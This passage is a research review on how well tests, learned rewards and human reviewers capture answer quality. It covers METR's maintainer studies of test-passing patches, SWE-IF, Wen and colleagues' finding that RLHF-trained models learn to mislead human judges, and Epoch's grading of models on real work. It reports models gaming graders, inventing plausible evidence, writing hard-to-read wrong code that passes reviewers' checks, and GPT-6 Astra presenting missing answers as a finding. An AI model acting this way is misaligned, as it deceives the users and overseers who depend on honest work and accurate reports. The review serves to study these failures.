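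Leaving the first grader's errors in place is risky too. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Training on exploitable tests can thus make a model more responsive to graders in general, including any the developer adds later.

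## Passing answers that people would reject

Checkers and learned scores are both proxies for what people want from an answer, so some researchers have also asked people to judge the answers. Most of this work is on code, because a program can pass its tests and still be unsuitable for the project it was written for.

### Code that passes but isn't ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, which came from those developers' own solutions, and it passed them in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that the projects could have merged into their code without further work.

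| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row differs much between the two columns, so a pass gave little information about the other four problems. But there were only four passing solutions, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. METR estimated that the passing solutions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These are rough estimates by people who don't maintain the projects. Both projects also have strict standards, most of which a script for private use could do without.

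METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study with real maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know who or what had written each patch. METR told them the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to overlook any missing tests.

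The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them, so one maintainer's rejection is far from proof that a patch is bad. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted approval rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rates, which means maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's counts imply that the maintainers approved a little under 40% of the models' passing patches.

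The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error estimates don't include the resulting uncertainty. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points.

The comparison with people is less fair because developers usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, whereas the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better anyway.

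Maintainers rejected passing patches mainly because the patch didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. In the first two cases, the tests had missed a fault that better tests could have caught. In the third, the patch may have worked as the tests indicated, but the maintainer also wanted code that others could read and change. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches had faults in their main function. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

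The adjusted gap also varied between projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference could come from the projects' standards or the reviewers' own. A reward model trained on one maintainer's decisions would learn both sets of standards.

METR also showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, to check whether the tests were rejecting valid patches. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid patches for only one of them. The sample wasn't random, and OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, but the result suggests that on these projects, passes need rechecking more often than failures.

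### What predicts which models programmers prefer

Programs can check some of the qualities that maintainers care about. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Vibe Checker*, collects 30 such requirements, including a maximum line length, a limit on the number of branches in a function and a set format for documentation. Most of the checks come from a linter, a tool that inspects code without running it. The researchers added five requirements to each of 2,195 problems from two benchmarks and tested 31 models.

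They then asked which mix of correctness and instruction following best predicts people's preferences. The preferences came from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its ratings for coding rest on more than 800,000 votes. The predictor was

$$\alpha\, I + (1-\alpha)\,F$$

where *F* is the share of the original problems a model solves, *I* is how often it follows a single added requirement, and α is the weight on instruction following.

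On BigCodeBench, a set of everyday programming tasks, the best α was 0.4 for Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and 0.7 for Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. The best weights were similar on LiveCodeBench, which has contest problems. Instruction following alone predicted the rankings better than correctness alone on the everyday tasks, by more than 0.1, but correctness predicted them better on the contest problems.

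A developer shouldn't copy these weights into a reward, because they describe differences between whole models, not between two answers to the same prompt. Zhong and colleagues also chose α on the same models they used to measure the correlation, and the options included α = 0 and α = 1, so the best mix couldn't do worse than either measure alone. They report that the mix did better by a clear margin, which is more informative than the fact that it did at least as well.

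The finding about everyday tasks may partly reflect how similar the models' scores were. Seven leading models solved between 46.5% and 52.3% of the BigCodeBench problems, so their correctness scores gave little basis for ranking them. On LiveCodeBench, the same models solved between 63.6% and 85.3%. If the models had differed more on everyday tasks, correctness might have predicted preferences better there too.

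A program can measure part of what people prefer, so a developer training a model can add a rule about line length or documentation to the checker and leave less for a learned score to cover. But with five such rules in the prompt, average success rates fell by about 6% of their original level on one benchmark and 7% on the other. These rules also can't replace a judgment of the whole answer, so Pyatkin and colleagues added a quality threshold to theirs.

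### Answers that convince people without being right

People are much less reliable when they have to judge correctness quickly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on rewards that imitate such judgments. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a difficult problem.

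For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a reward model that had learned from votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people judged programs by running two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

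The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
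| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong more than half the time.

The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the change. But the wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. People therefore relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the reviewers find the error. On the questions, the policy learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue more consistently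 for the wrong choice.

When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. A thorough checker would have been the better signal on both tasks.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than it first seems, because the reward came from a checker with too few tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reported a much milder outcome with about three tests per task, so weak tests don't always cause this much harm. The time limit matters too, because finishing a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes means reading more than 1,000 words a minute. Wen and colleagues also used models with only 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards.

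Zhou's runs in 2026 showed the same pattern with automatic judges. Those judges had no time limit, so haste can't be the only cause.

### Work graded by the people who do it

Reviewers can judge work better when they know the job and have time to examine the result. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff does, such as designing charts, writing short reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help and about the same background information a new employee would get.

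In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch graded AI models' work against the standards it sets for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A checker that tested only whether the experiment had run and the percentages were right would have accepted this work.

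In November, Hong (2026) reported results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

A higher place on the index doesn't guarantee better work either. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, yet the two roughly tied on Epoch's tasks. The tie could be partly chance, since there were only 11 tasks, and another employer might value different things.

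The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also writes that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This fits Epoch's result, but it is one reviewer's impression and doesn't show that OpenAI's choice of rewards caused this behavior.

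### Which human judgments to follow

The people who will maintain code should decide whether it is easy to maintain. If an experienced maintainer finds a patch too convoluted to accept, that objection stands even if the patch passed its tests. Similarly, the person who made a request usually knows best what it was for. But the 68% approval rate for patches that had already been merged shows how much such judgments vary. A developer who wants to train on them should collect several for each answer, or the reward model will learn one reviewer's habits.

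Human judgments of correctness deserve deference only when the reviewer could have checked the answer. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of correct programs. At the rates Wen and colleagues measured for approval of incorrect programs, a reviewer's approval would multiply the odds that a program is correct by 2.7 before training and by only 1.7 afterwards. A failed test is normally much stronger evidence, provided the test is sound.

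A reviewer's objection is more useful when it identifies a specific fault. If a maintainer names an input on which a patch fails despite passing the tests, anyone can check the failure by running that input, and the developer can add it to the tests. Such an objection should override the pass even if every other reviewer approved the patch.

People also judge correctness better when they have more time. For Wen and colleagues' reading questions, the verdicts of groups of three to five people with no time limit were reliable enough to serve as the ground truth, while readers with three minutes approved most of the trained policies' wrong answers.
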